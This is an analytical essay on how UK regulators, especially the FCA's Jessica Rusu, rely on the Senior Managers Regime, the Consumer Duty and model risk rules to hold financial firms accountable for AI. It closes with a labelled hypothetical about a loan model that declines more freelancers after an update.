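# Jessica Rusu on AI accountability under the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty

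## What does Jessica Rusu argue about responsibility for AI?

Jessica Rusu is chief data, information and intelligence officer at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers and behave in markets. Since 2022 she has argued that financial firms and the people who run them are responsible for what the AI systems they use do, and that existing UK rules already make them so. The FCA has acted on that view by declining to write rules specifically for AI, so some 50,000 firms must work out from general rules what they owe their customers when AI does part of the work.

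Before joining the FCA in 2021, Rusu was chief data officer at the lender Chetwood Financial, where she led the use of AI models in consumer lending, according to *Jessica Rusu*, an official biography from Companies House. Her earlier jobs included finance and analytics at eBay and stress testing at GE Capital. At the FCA, she is responsible for technology, data science, digital intelligence and cyber security, but not enforcement. She is also responsible for its innovation services, including the "sandboxes" in which firms try out new products with the regulator's help.

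Rusu bases her argument on three existing sets of requirements. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) makes named individuals answerable for parts of a financial firm. The Consumer Duty, in force since 31 July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Model risk management is the older discipline of finding and limiting harm from wrong or misused models. Banks and insurers have a second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England and supervises their soundness.

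### The argument of November 2022

Rusu (2022) sets out her position most fully in *AI: Moving from fear to trust*, an early speech given to an industry summit on 9 November 2022. The FCA and the Bank of England had recently published a discussion paper on whether existing regulation could cope with AI or whether the technology needed a new approach. Rusu argued that humans have agency and AI systems do not, and that treating the systems as agents would risk taking accountability for decisions away from firms. In her view, existing rules, above all the SMCR, already offer a way to keep firms accountable, so regulators should use those rules and adapt them as the technology changes.

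Much of Rusu's speech was about how models go wrong. A hiring algorithm trained on past applicants will tend to reproduce the old mix of people. Bias can also come from the choice of model and the features it uses. Some results are hard to explain, and finely tuned models are prone to go wrong after launch as the data changes and oversight declines. Rusu saw these problems as familiar. The US Federal Reserve warned in 2011 guidance that misused model outputs could lead to financial loss, poor decisions and damaged reputations, and she thought the warning still held.

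This is the best support she offered for adapting the rules, because each of these faults can be traced to someone's decision about data, design or monitoring. The evidence was about the AI in use three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which was mostly statistical models that scored or sorted.

Rusu then named three practical challenges for any system of AI governance. Firms have to decide who monitors, controls and supervises a model from design through to evaluation in use. They need a framework for novel difficulties such as explainability, the ability to say why a model produced a given result. And governance has to help create a community of people with shared skills and technical understanding. She closed the discussion by placing responsibility "with the firm", which doesn't settle who within the firm should oversee a model. A bank can accept responsibility for a lending model while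 its technology, risk and lending departments each assume that another is monitoring it.

Rusu's claim about agency matters less to her argument than its prominence suggests. She did not define agency or give a test for it that a machine would fail. Her stated reason was that firms may escape responsibility if people attribute agency to AI. That is a reason not to *treat* AI as an agent, whether or not it is one. Recognising someone as an agent does not usually release their employer from responsibility either. A bank's traders and advisers are agents, and the bank still answers for what they do at work. Her argument requires only a rule that a firm cannot use its software's behaviour as an excuse, and that rule would hold even if an AI system did turn out to make its own decisions.

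Rusu's slogan was also the FCA's position, and she has been one of its main exponents. On 16 November, a week after her speech, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke at the annual dinner of UK Finance, a trade body. In that speech, *Rolling regulation forwards*, Rathi (2022) warned against attributing agency to AI in nearly the same words as Rusu. He placed the principle under the Consumer Duty, which she had not mentioned, and specified that responsibility ends up with "the human leaders at the top of firms". The following July, in *Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence*, Rathi (2023) again paired the Senior Managers Regime with the Duty and said that the FCA would add rules or guidance only where necessary.

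### From an open question to "no new rules"

Her confidence in the existing rules grew unevenly. In *Building better foundations in AI*, a speech on 24 January 2023 at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Rusu (2023) said the SMCR gave the FCA the right framework for responding quickly to AI. But she also said that one of the most significant questions in finance was whether clarifying the existing framework would be enough. She told the story of the Oxo Tower in London, where planners had banned illuminated advertising, so the makers of Oxo stock cubes installed windows in the shape of a circle, a cross and another circle. Her moral was that rules have unintended consequences and that regulators should focus on outcomes. This objection to detailed rules is separate from her later one about speed, and arguably better, since firms can sidestep a precise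 rule even when the technology hasn't changed.

By 17 April, Rusu (2023) sounded less certain. She mentioned neither the SMCR nor the Consumer Duty, and said the FCA was working through what the appropriate framework for AI could look like.

Rusu (2023) set out her position more fully on 5 October in *AI: Flipping the coin in financial services*. This time she also discussed the Consumer Duty, which had come into force that summer, and said that it and the SMCR together gave the FCA the tools it needed to address material risks from AI. She said the SMCR holds senior managers "ultimately accountable" for their firm's activities, including its use of AI, "insofar as they impact on regulated activities". She added that firms stay responsible for the resilience of services they outsource.

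The Senior Managers Regime covers AI only when a regulated firm uses it for a regulated activity. When a bank rents a model from a technology company, the bank's managers remain answerable for how the bank uses it. But when a member of the public asks a general chatbot about a pension, there may be no regulated firm involved, and so no senior manager to hold to account.

A year later, Rusu (2024) was more tentative again. *Ten years of FCA innovation* repeated the FCA's view that the existing frameworks could mitigate many of the risks of AI, and invited comments on how they might need to adapt. Rusu (2025) was firmer in *AI for growth* on 29 April 2025, saying that the SMCR and the Consumer Duty gave the FCA "enough regulatory bite" to make new AI rules unnecessary. On 1 July, Rusu (2025) repeated this in *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* and added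 two reasons: rules could not keep pace with AI, and doing without them gave the UK a competitive advantage.

In September, Rusu (2025) returned in *Regulating for growth* to saying that the frameworks mitigate "many of the risks". "Many" is easier to defend than "enough", but she drew the same conclusion from it. The position had not changed by May 2026, when she appeared on Data & AI Mastery, a podcast from the training company Cambridge Spark. The podcast's notes describe the FCA as having deliberately avoided AI-specific rules.

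In these speeches, Rusu gives reasons for keeping responsibility with firms and for preferring rules about outcomes to rules about technology. But she asserts that the SMCR and the Duty are sufficient without arguing for it. She describes what the two regimes require and infers that they will work, and none of the speeches cites a case in which the FCA used either of them against a firm or a manager over AI. There is little dispute that the rules apply to AI, but that is a separate question from whether they suffice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the SMCR and the regulators' requirements on model risk as already covering AI, while noting that the regulators themselves acknowledge firms need more clarity about how they apply.

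### From the firm to a named manager

In November 2022 Rusu placed responsibility with the firm, but by October 2023 she placed it with senior managers. She did not comment on the change, and Rathi had made the same shift within a single speech. These are different claims, and the premise about agency supports only the first. If machines cannot bear responsibility, some person or organisation must, but that could be the company, its chief executive, the head of the business that uses the model, the team that built it, or the supplier that sold it.

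The SMCR singles out a senior manager. It is a law with its own purposes, and it applies to AI because it applies to everything a firm does in its regulated business. This is a reasonable foundation, but it makes the argument only as good as the regime's way of matching people to activities. In October 2025, MPs pressed Rusu's colleague David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, on who would answer for a model that went wrong. He agreed that it would primarily be the chief executive and the chief risk officer, then said that it could be the head of the business unit. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he adds that "somebody has to be accountable". Few would disagree, but managers would need more detail to know whether they are the ones accountable.

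A firm's responsibility is also stricter than a senior manager's. A firm can break a rule even if no individual has failed, because a senior manager is only required to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Suppose an insurer's pricing model overcharges a group of customers. The insurer may owe them redress whatever its executives knew. But if the executive in charge of pricing commissioned sensible tests, read the results and still missed the fault, nobody may be personally to blame under the regime. "Ultimately accountable" fairly describes who must answer the regulator's questions, but that person will not necessarily bear the consequences.

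### How far the argument from speed reaches

In July 2025 Rusu questioned how the FCA, given the way it makes policy, could possibly write rules that keep up with AI. *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, reports that Rathi said in December that the technology changes "every three to six months".

When the Treasury Committee asked Rusu about competition and growth, she said that other jurisdictions had written rules early, and that if the FCA had done the same, it would now be thinking about changing them. For example, a regulator might have labelled credit decisions high-risk and banned AI from them, but she had since seen many compelling cases in which AI gave borrowers better outcomes. Her example is an argument against bans, but a much weaker one against conditions. The best-known statute, the EU's AI Act, imposes conditions, and BCLP describes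 it as setting prescriptive obligations for high-risk systems. The regulator in her example also misjudges a risk, which regulators can do whether they write rules early or late.

Rules that name a technique or a type of model date quickly, but a rule about who is responsible, or what a customer should receive, need not mention the technology at all. The SMCR and the Consumer Duty are both rules of this second kind. The pace of change in AI is therefore a good reason to prefer broad rules to detailed ones, but it does not show that the existing broad rules are complete. For instance, a requirement for each firm to record which manager is responsible for each AI system would date no faster than the SMCR has.

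The argument applies more strongly to guidance, since worked examples go out of date. But a regulator can revise guidance far more easily than a rule, and the question managers most want answered, how much checking is enough, does not change with every new model. The Treasury Committee also distinguished between guidance and rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on the level of assurance expected from senior managers.

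The FCA does not seem to think that speed rules out guidance either. In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, Rusu (2026) said there would be "no new rules" but promised examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) provided some in October, but Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

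His complaint bears on the competitive advantage that Rusu claims. In her July 2025 speech, she offered no comparison with other countries to support the claim, and she reported some evidence against it. The FCA had received 70 responses to its plans for AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms check new AI tools alongside supervisors, and Rusu said some respondents feared that ambiguous governance frameworks were stopping firms from innovating. In 2023, she had heard firms welcome the legal certainty of a principles-based framework. Both accounts may be true, of different firms or at different stages of adoption. By the time of her April 2025 speech, three-quarters of firms had adopted some form of AI, mostly for internal purposes. Rusu said technology chiefs kept asking her whether they could use it with customers at all, and she answered that they could.

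Live Testing is a sensible way to give that answer in detail, but it reaches very few firms. The scheme had received 51 applications by September 2025, in an industry of about 50,000 firms. Rusu told MPs that the FCA meant to publish what firms tested and the results so that others could learn, which amounts to indirect guidance.

The speed of AI development also challenges existing rules. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, argued that the FCA should rethink how it regulates because AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports Rusu's remark that AI is moving faster than any regulatory framework was designed to. Parliament and the regulators designed the SMCR before these developments in AI. When Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, asked Rusu in October 2025 whether she could foresee any need for Parliament to set limits,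 Rusu declined to predict that AI would never require regulation.

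## Which senior manager answers for an AI system, and is a dedicated AI role needed?

The SMCR has no category for AI. A senior manager answers for an AI system because the system does part of the work that the manager oversees, so which manager is responsible depends on how the firm has divided up its business.

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for their banks' failures. The regulators define a set of Senior Management Functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chief operations officer, and a firm generally needs the regulators' approval before it fills one. With each application, the firm submits a Statement of Responsibilities, which records the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. The regulators also list Prescribed Responsibilities, which are specific duties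 that a firm must assign to a senior manager. The firm itself must certify each year that a larger group of staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs.

Banks, insurers and the largest of the firms that only the FCA supervises, known as "enhanced" firms, must also ensure that every activity, business area and management function has one or more senior managers with overall responsibility for it. Any use of AI in these firms therefore falls within some senior manager's responsibilities, as the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022) points out. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA published this discussion paper a month before Rusu's first major speech on AI.

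### Where AI falls now

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to set credit card limits. If the system crashes and customers' cards stop working, the chief operations officer, whose role covers technology systems, is likely to answer for it. If nobody checked whether the limits were affordable, the fault may lie with the chief risk officer, who manages the firm's risk controls. If the system works as designed but treats some customers unfairly, the head of the card business chose to use it and answers for the results. Large banks also have a senior manager responsible for model risk. The chief executive is responsible for the whole business, and is the natural person to ask when nobody else's Statement of Responsibilities covers the problem.

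Several of these people may be responsible for the same failure, and the regulators can pursue more than one of them. When Geale told MPs who might answer for a faulty model, he left out the chief operations officer, although the discussion paper had assigned technology systems to that role. His answer may have been incomplete, but a bank that relied on it would be monitoring the wrong people for some kinds of failure.

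The discussion paper leaves the choice to each firm, since the right person depends on how the firm is organised and where it uses AI. This is sensible for a large bank with well-drafted Statements of Responsibilities. It is less helpful for "core" and "limited scope" firms, the two lighter tiers of the regime, which include most of the firms the FCA regulates. These firms have neither a chief operations function nor a chief risk function, and the rule against gaps in responsibility does not apply to them.

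A small investment adviser that buys an AI tool to draft its recommendations may have only its directors, a compliance officer and a money-laundering reporting officer as senior managers. Their Statements of Responsibilities may not mention the tool or the work it does. If the firm has a chief executive, that person will usually be answerable for the tool by default.

The 2026 reforms to the SMCR could mean that more firms no longer have to put a senior manager over every part of their business, including the parts that use AI. A firm loses that obligation when it drops out of the enhanced tier. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) sets out the first phase of the reforms, which mostly took effect on 24 April and included changes to Statements of Responsibilities and to the thresholds for becoming an enhanced firm. The accountancy firm Buzzacott reported in *Culture, conduct, and accountability* that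 the FCA planned to raise the financial thresholds by 30% to reflect inflation. The law firm CMS says in *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) that the regulators adopted their proposals largely as consulted on.

A proposed second phase would go further, letting firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear this could let unsuitable people through. The regulators would also end certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). These changes need legislation, and the bill was still before Parliament in early November, when Salem and Borley (2026) argued for it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*.

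Neither phase aims to change who answers for a breach. The law firm HFW writes in *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) that the government and the regulators both aim to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

### What the regulator has to prove

Senior managers have a statutory duty of responsibility under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, but being responsible for an activity is not enough to make them liable for a breach in it. To enforce the duty, a regulator must establish that the firm breached a regulatory requirement, that the senior manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. Parliament legislated in 2013 for managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it put the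 burden on the regulator instead.

The regulators can also use the Conduct Rules, which bind individuals directly. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. On either route, much of the argument would be about whether the manager's steps were reasonable.

The law compares a manager with a competent person in the same job. A head of lending, for example, is not expected to know how to audit a neural network but should know to ask whether somebody has. The regulators' guidance gives detailed examples of reasonable steps, but it dates from when automated decision-making was less common and does not mention AI. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators acknowledged this in 2022 and suggested considering what would be reasonable at each stage of a system's life. Before launch,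 a manager might ask about the quality of the training data and the testing. After launch, they might check that the system is monitored and can be switched off. If something goes wrong, the firm may have to reverse decisions or compensate people.

This is a sensible list of topics, but a manager cannot tell from it how much testing is enough, and managers were still asking in 2026. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail financial services, reported that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give firms more confidence to delegate decisions to AI. In *The Mills Review* (2026), he recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate that they have taken those steps.

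### The TSB precedent

Neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have penalised a senior manager over an AI system so far. The FCA does investigate senior managers, however, and had 47 such investigations open in April 2022, according to FCA figures cited by the law firm Macfarlanes in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*.

The nearest precedent is a more ordinary technology failure at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved from an IT platform run by its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by SABIS, the IT arm of its new owner, Sabadell. The move disrupted online, mobile and telephone banking and affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. The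 PRA had already fined the bank £18.9 million, after a similar discount.

The PRA fined Abarca for the way he had satisfied himself that SABIS was ready, not for the faults in the software. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence in the platform, although some tests were unfinished and its own suppliers had qualified their assurances. The PRA considered the letter partly a statement of good intentions. Abarca vouched for it in a single paragraph of a memo recommending the move, and the board's papers did not include the letter itself.

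He had also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that went live earlier. The PRA acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the migration once, but found his conduct "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

A manager who approves a vendor's AI model based on the vendor's own test results is in much the same position. On the PRA's reasoning, they should examine and challenge the evidence behind the vendor's assurance, check again if early use goes badly, and tell the board about the caveats. They can do this without understanding the model's inner workings.

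The case against them would be harder to prove, though. The PRA could point to specific tests that were unfinished when SABIS wrote its letter. With a language model that gives different answers to the same question, the regulator would have to prove which tests a reasonable manager would have demanded, and experts may disagree about that.

Macfarlanes also noted that the case left open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by the people who report to them, because the PRA criticised Abarca's own conduct. Many AI failures will be of this kind. For example, a data scientist might choose the wrong training data, or a product team might switch off an alert, and the senior manager would learn of it afterwards. The case also did not test how the duty of responsibility applies to a technology failure, because the PRA relied on Conduct Rule 2 instead.

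The PRA had little difficulty establishing who was responsible. Abarca held a catch-all function, "other overall responsibility" (SMF18), and his Statement of Responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The PRA did not need a special function for IT migrations because TSB had recorded in writing that Abarca was in charge of this one.

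### The question the regulators asked

In their 2022 discussion paper, the regulators asked whether AI should have a dedicated Senior Management Function, a Prescribed Responsibility, or both. A dedicated function would create a distinct role whose holder the regulators would vet. A Prescribed Responsibility would be a milder change, adding AI to the duties of an existing senior manager. The regulators suggested that AI might not yet be important or widespread enough to justify either change. That was a fair point in 2022, but it is much less convincing now that most firms use AI.

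In their formal consultation questions, the regulators asked only about the Prescribed Responsibility. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), published that October, summarised the 54 responses to the paper. Most respondents opposed adding this responsibility. Several thought that a firm had too many uses of AI for one person to cover, or that existing responsibilities already covered them. Many wanted the business areas using AI to remain accountable for it. Two feared overloading the chief operations officer, who would be most likely to receive the new duty. Those in favour thought it would give firms an incentive to take accountability seriously, and two said it would give regulators a single person to contact.

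These replies are weaker evidence against a dedicated function than they look. Nobody had formally asked about one, and the worry about overloading the chief operations officer is, if anything, a reason to create a separate role. Banks and industry bodies sent more than two-fifths of the responses, and banks' senior managers would bear the new liability. Most respondents thought that firms' governance was adequate for AI or becoming so, yet several asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for AI's results sits within a firm. These may have been different respondents, but if the existing structures are working, it is odd that anyone needed this clarified.

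The regulators have not pursued the idea since. When the Mills Review came out in July 2026, the FCA (2026) said relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with change. Mills found that no firm wanted the accountability model to change, and none of his seven recommendations would create an AI function. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

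### Would a dedicated role help?

The simplest argument for a dedicated role is that it would make clear who is in charge. The AI Public-Private Forum, an expert group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA in 2020, reported that firms were unsure how to split responsibility for AI among senior managers. A manager with sole responsibility could not claim to have thought that a colleague was overseeing the system.

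A dedicated role could also improve expertise. The forum warned that boards and senior managers might not understand the technology well enough to govern it. Because the law judges managers by the standard of their own job, an AI officer would have to meet a higher technical standard than a head of lending. IOSCO, the standard-setting body for securities regulators, also says that regulators should consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI, and that people with the relevant skills should sign off its deployment. But IOSCO's wording allows for a group, so existing senior managers could share these responsibilities without a dedicated role.

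One argument against a dedicated role is that different parts of a firm use AI for different purposes. One officer at a large bank would have to oversee systems for detecting fraud, pricing loans, answering customers and writing code, and would know less about each system than the people running it. The firm would also have to decide what counts as AI. Most respondents to the discussion paper opposed a regulatory definition, arguing that it would soon be out of date, would cover too much or too little, and would encourage firms to design their systems to fall outside it.

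The more serious danger is that other managers would stop feeling responsible. The head of lending would still be legally accountable for lending, but if an approved AI officer had signed off the lending model, relying on that officer would start to look like a reasonable step, and the case against the head of lending would be harder to prove. Mills argues that personal accountability could discourage firms from putting growth above everything else and treating fines as a business expense. This works best when the person who gains from the growth is also the one at risk, and a dedicated AI role could shift that risk to someone else.

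Money laundering, like AI, can turn up in almost any part of a firm, yet the regime gives it a dedicated function, the money-laundering reporting officer, even in many small firms. So the spread of AI across a business does not rule out a dedicated role. But the reporting officer has a distinct task. Staff bring their suspicions to this person, who decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. There is no such task for AI at present. Most of what an AI officer would do, such as testing systems and monitoring their performance, is work that people in the technology, risk and business departments should already be doing. The comparison would be much closer if firms had to report serious AI incidents to a regulator.

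Some respondents in 2023 favoured a middle option, a central committee to approve AI across the firm. The Bank of England noted that a firm could have one and still hold business areas accountable. The discussion paper also raised the possibility of a certification role for staff who develop or deploy AI, modelled on the existing one for people who approve trading algorithms. That would put expertise close to the systems without reducing the senior manager's responsibility, but it would add certified staff while the regulators are trying to remove certification from more than a hundred thousand people.

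Rusu has not publicly proposed or rejected a dedicated AI role. She co-signed the foreword to the discussion paper that raised the question, with Mills and the Bank's Victoria Saporta, but this did not commit her to an answer. She prefers technology-neutral rules, which is a reason not to define a role by AI, but her worry that firms might escape responsibility is a reason to make somebody explicitly responsible.

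Requiring each firm to record which senior manager answers for each important use of AI could meet both concerns without a new function. Several respondents in 2023 observed that firms could do this in their existing Statements of Responsibilities, and TSB's record of who ran its migration shows how useful such an entry can be. For a large bank, the requirement would mostly clarify responsibilities it already has to allocate. It would make more difference to a core firm, which currently does not have to put a senior manager in charge of every part of its business.

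## What must a firm do to prevent and detect harm from AI?

A manager recorded as responsible for an AI system will have to explain its failures, but needs to look to the Consumer Duty and model risk management for how to prevent them. The Duty covers what happens to customers, whether a person or an AI system made the decision, while model risk management covers the model itself. Even an accurate model can lead to harm, for example if it identifies customers who won't notice a price rise and the firm charges them more.

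### The Consumer Duty

In October 2023, Rusu listed the three cross-cutting rules that expand on the Duty's principle of good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four areas that the FCA calls outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

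Firms have to work out for themselves how the Consumer Duty applies to AI. They must act in good faith, which means dealing honestly, fairly and openly, so a firm that used a model to raise prices for its least attentive customers would probably break this rule even if all the model's predictions were correct. The rule on foreseeable harm covers what a firm fails to do as well as what it does, but the firm is judged on what it knew or should have known at the time. Firms must also support customers' financial objectives, and an AI tool that prompted cautious savers to trade every week would do little to support theirs.

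The rules on the four outcomes are more specific. A firm must design each product for a defined group of customers and check that the product reaches them, including when a recommendation system decides who sees it. The price must be reasonable for the benefits, so an insurer that lets an algorithm set premiums must still be able to show that customers get fair value. The firm must give customers information they can understand, in time for them to use it, and this includes a chatbot's answers. Customers must also be able to get help, complain or cancel without unreasonable obstacles, and a chatbot that never hands them over to a person is probably such an obstacle.

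Firms must then monitor the results their customers get, find out whether some groups do worse than others with the same product, and act on what they find. The board must review a report on this at least once a year. A firm should be able to explain any difference between groups, but a difference is not automatically a breach. For example, a motor insurer may charge riskier drivers more.

This is probably the Duty's most useful requirement for AI, because a model can serve most customers well and a minority very badly. It is also hard to meet, because a lender knows its applicants' incomes but may hold no data on their health or ethnicity, and it cannot compare outcomes between groups without a way to identify them.

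The FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice cover the Consumer Duty, vulnerable customers, governance and operational resilience. According to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), supervisors will look more closely at how firms use AI. The lawyers advise firms to compare each use with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready.

### Who counts as a customer, and what redress exists

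Retail customers are mainly individuals, along with some small businesses, depending on the product. They include prospective customers, so a bank owes the Duty to someone whose loan application it rejects. As Rusu pointed out, they also include people who aren't the firm's direct clients. For example, a company that designs an investment fund has duties to savers who buy it through another firm's adviser, if the company's decisions materially influence how they fare. But the Duty binds only firms the FCA regulates. If fifty banks use the same credit-scoring model from an unregulated technology company, each bank, but not the technology company, owes the Duty to its applicants.

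A firm that discovers it has caused customers foreseeable harm must take appropriate steps to put things right, including compensation where appropriate, even if nobody has complained. A customer whose complaint the firm does not resolve can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the firm to pay. The FCA can also require firms to compensate large groups of customers. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, because the FCA decided against giving them that right, but they may have claims under other laws, such as those on discrimination.

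Complaints are unlikely to reveal much of the harm AI does. People who are refused a loan don't know how the lender treated similar applicants. Usually only the firm that caused the harm has the data to find it, so customers' protection depends heavily on how well the firm monitors itself.

### From Rusu's list of faults to the PRA's principles

In 2022, Rusu described four kinds of fault that arise at different points in a model's life. Sample bias comes from unrepresentative data. Model bias comes from the choice of features, settings and type of model during training. She warned that tools which select models automatically can make it worse. Poor explainability becomes a problem when a customer or supervisor asks for a reason. Model drift happens after launch, as conditions move away from those in the training data.

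Rusu also cited a survey in which firms named biased and unrepresentative data as the biggest risk to consumers and lack of explainability as the biggest risk to themselves. A firm that concentrated on explainability could explain its model very well and still be using an unfair one.

Rusu called the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance a global benchmark for managing these risks, but the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from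 it. The third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is slightly more guarded. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it says only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

The American guidance was never binding on UK firms, but Rusu cited it as evidence that the risks of AI were familiar. The regulators responsible for it have now decided that the newest kinds of AI need separate consideration, and they plan to ask how banks use them.

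The UK has taken the opposite approach. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It defines a model broadly enough to include systems whose output is not a number. The PRA explains in its policy statement on the principles (2023) that it wanted to include machine-learning systems that recommend products to customers. As worded, the definition seems to cover many uses of language models too.

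SS1/23 has five principles:

1. A bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by importance and complexity, so that the riskiest get the most checks. Poor explainability and potential bias can both raise a model's ranking.
2. The board should decide how much model risk the bank will accept, including how many errors it will tolerate, and appoint a senior manager to run the whole system of controls.
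3. Developers should use data that represent the bank's customers, look for inappropriate bias, and test the model under different conditions, repeating the tests after any material change.
4. People who did not build the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, should review it before use and periodically afterwards. Staff should also monitor its performance against set limits.
5. When a model performs badly, the bank should have a procedure for adjusting its results or restricting its use.

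The manager appointed under the second principle should be the most senior person responsible for the bank's model risks, and the bank should record this role in that person's Statement of Responsibilities. The bank may split the role between several managers. The PRA states that the appointment does not relieve the people who own, build or use an individual model of their own responsibilities.

That is close to the Prescribed Responsibility for AI that most respondents to the 2022 discussion paper opposed. Yet respondents to the PRA's consultation on models welcomed having an accountable individual, and agreed that the chief risk officer would probably be the best choice. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but the industry is very unlikely to have objected simply to making one person accountable for a bank-wide risk.

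### Most firms are outside SS1/23

The PRA's SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover insurers, credit unions, the UK branches of foreign banks, or smaller banks that use the regulator's standard formulas. It also does not cover the mortgage brokers, financial advisers, payment companies and non-bank lenders that the FCA regulates but the PRA does not supervise.

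The PRA had proposed to cover every bank, with lighter treatment for small ones. It narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which banks counted as small, and promised to return to the excluded banks later. The scope still depended on internal-model approval in April 2026, when the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) directed banks without that approval to an older, narrower statement on models for stress testing. The same document clarified that banks do not have to meet SS1/23 to get approval.

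Firms outside SS1/23 still have to manage their risks. The PRA expects every bank to control its models, and the FCA has general rules on systems and controls. But a non-bank lender could use the same credit model as a large bank without being told to keep an inventory of its models, appoint a manager for model risk or have independent staff check the model. The model risk management that Rusu refers to as part of the existing framework is a set of detailed expectations for some large banks, but little more than good practice for most firms the FCA regulates.

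### An invented example: 1,200 more refusals

Suppose a large bank covered by SS1/23 uses a model rented from a supplier to assess 40,000 loan applications a month, and declines 20% of them. After the supplier updates the model, the bank declines 23%. Most of the increase falls on applicants with irregular incomes, such as freelancers and seasonal workers. These figures are invented.

| Applicants | Applications a month | Declined before | Declined after | Increase |
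|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular incomes | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 1,520 (38%) | 720 |
| Everyone else | 36,000 | 7,200 (20%) | 7,680 (21.3%) | 480 |
| Total | 40,000 | 8,000 (20%) | 9,200 (23%) | 1,200 |

The bank's alarm sounds if the overall refusal rate moves by five percentage points. The rate has moved by three, so the alarm has not sounded, although applicants with irregular incomes, who make up a tenth of the total, account for 60% of the extra refusals. If nothing changed for everyone else, the bank could decline 70% of applicants with irregular incomes before the overall rate reached 25% and set off the alarm.

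The bank should have found the problem before the update went live. In SS1/23, the PRA expects it to test material changes by comparing the model's results before and after the change with actual outcomes. The bank could have run both versions on old applications and looked at who would now be refused. The overall refusal rate would have risen by three percentage points, which may look tolerable, but splitting the results by type of income would have shown a rise of 18 points for one group.

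The bank should have its own criteria for deciding which changes are material, even if the supplier described the update as minor. The PRA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

SS1/23 does not list the groups a bank should compare, but the Duty directs attention to customers who might do worse than others. The FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers gives erratic income as a sign of low financial resilience, so a lender would struggle to argue that it had no reason to look at customers with erratic incomes.

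A better alarm would have caught the change within a month of the new version going live. With 4,000 applicants and a normal rate of 20%, chance would typically move the group's monthly rate by about 0.6 of a percentage point. An alarm set at three points would therefore rarely go off by chance, though seasonal changes in who applies would cause some false alarms. This works less well for small groups. With only 100 applicants, chance would typically move the rate by four points, and the bank might have to combine several months of data to tell whether anything was wrong.

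The harm was probably foreseeable from the start. The bank may not have known that this update would hurt freelancers, but it knew that changes to a model can introduce bias, and it had a practical way to check. After the first month's figures came in, the bank would have very little excuse.

But a refusal isn't always harmful. The Duty does not oblige a bank to lend to people who cannot afford to repay, and a loan may harm them more than a refusal would. So the bank needs to know whether the higher refusal rate has a sound credit reason.

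It can look for one in its existing loans. The old version accepted 3,200 applicants with irregular incomes each month, and the bank can identify which of those borrowers the new version would reject. It should use loans old enough for repayment problems to have appeared. If these borrowers defaulted much more often than the bank accepts elsewhere, the update may have corrected a mistake in the old model, and the bank's failure was that it didn't notice the change.

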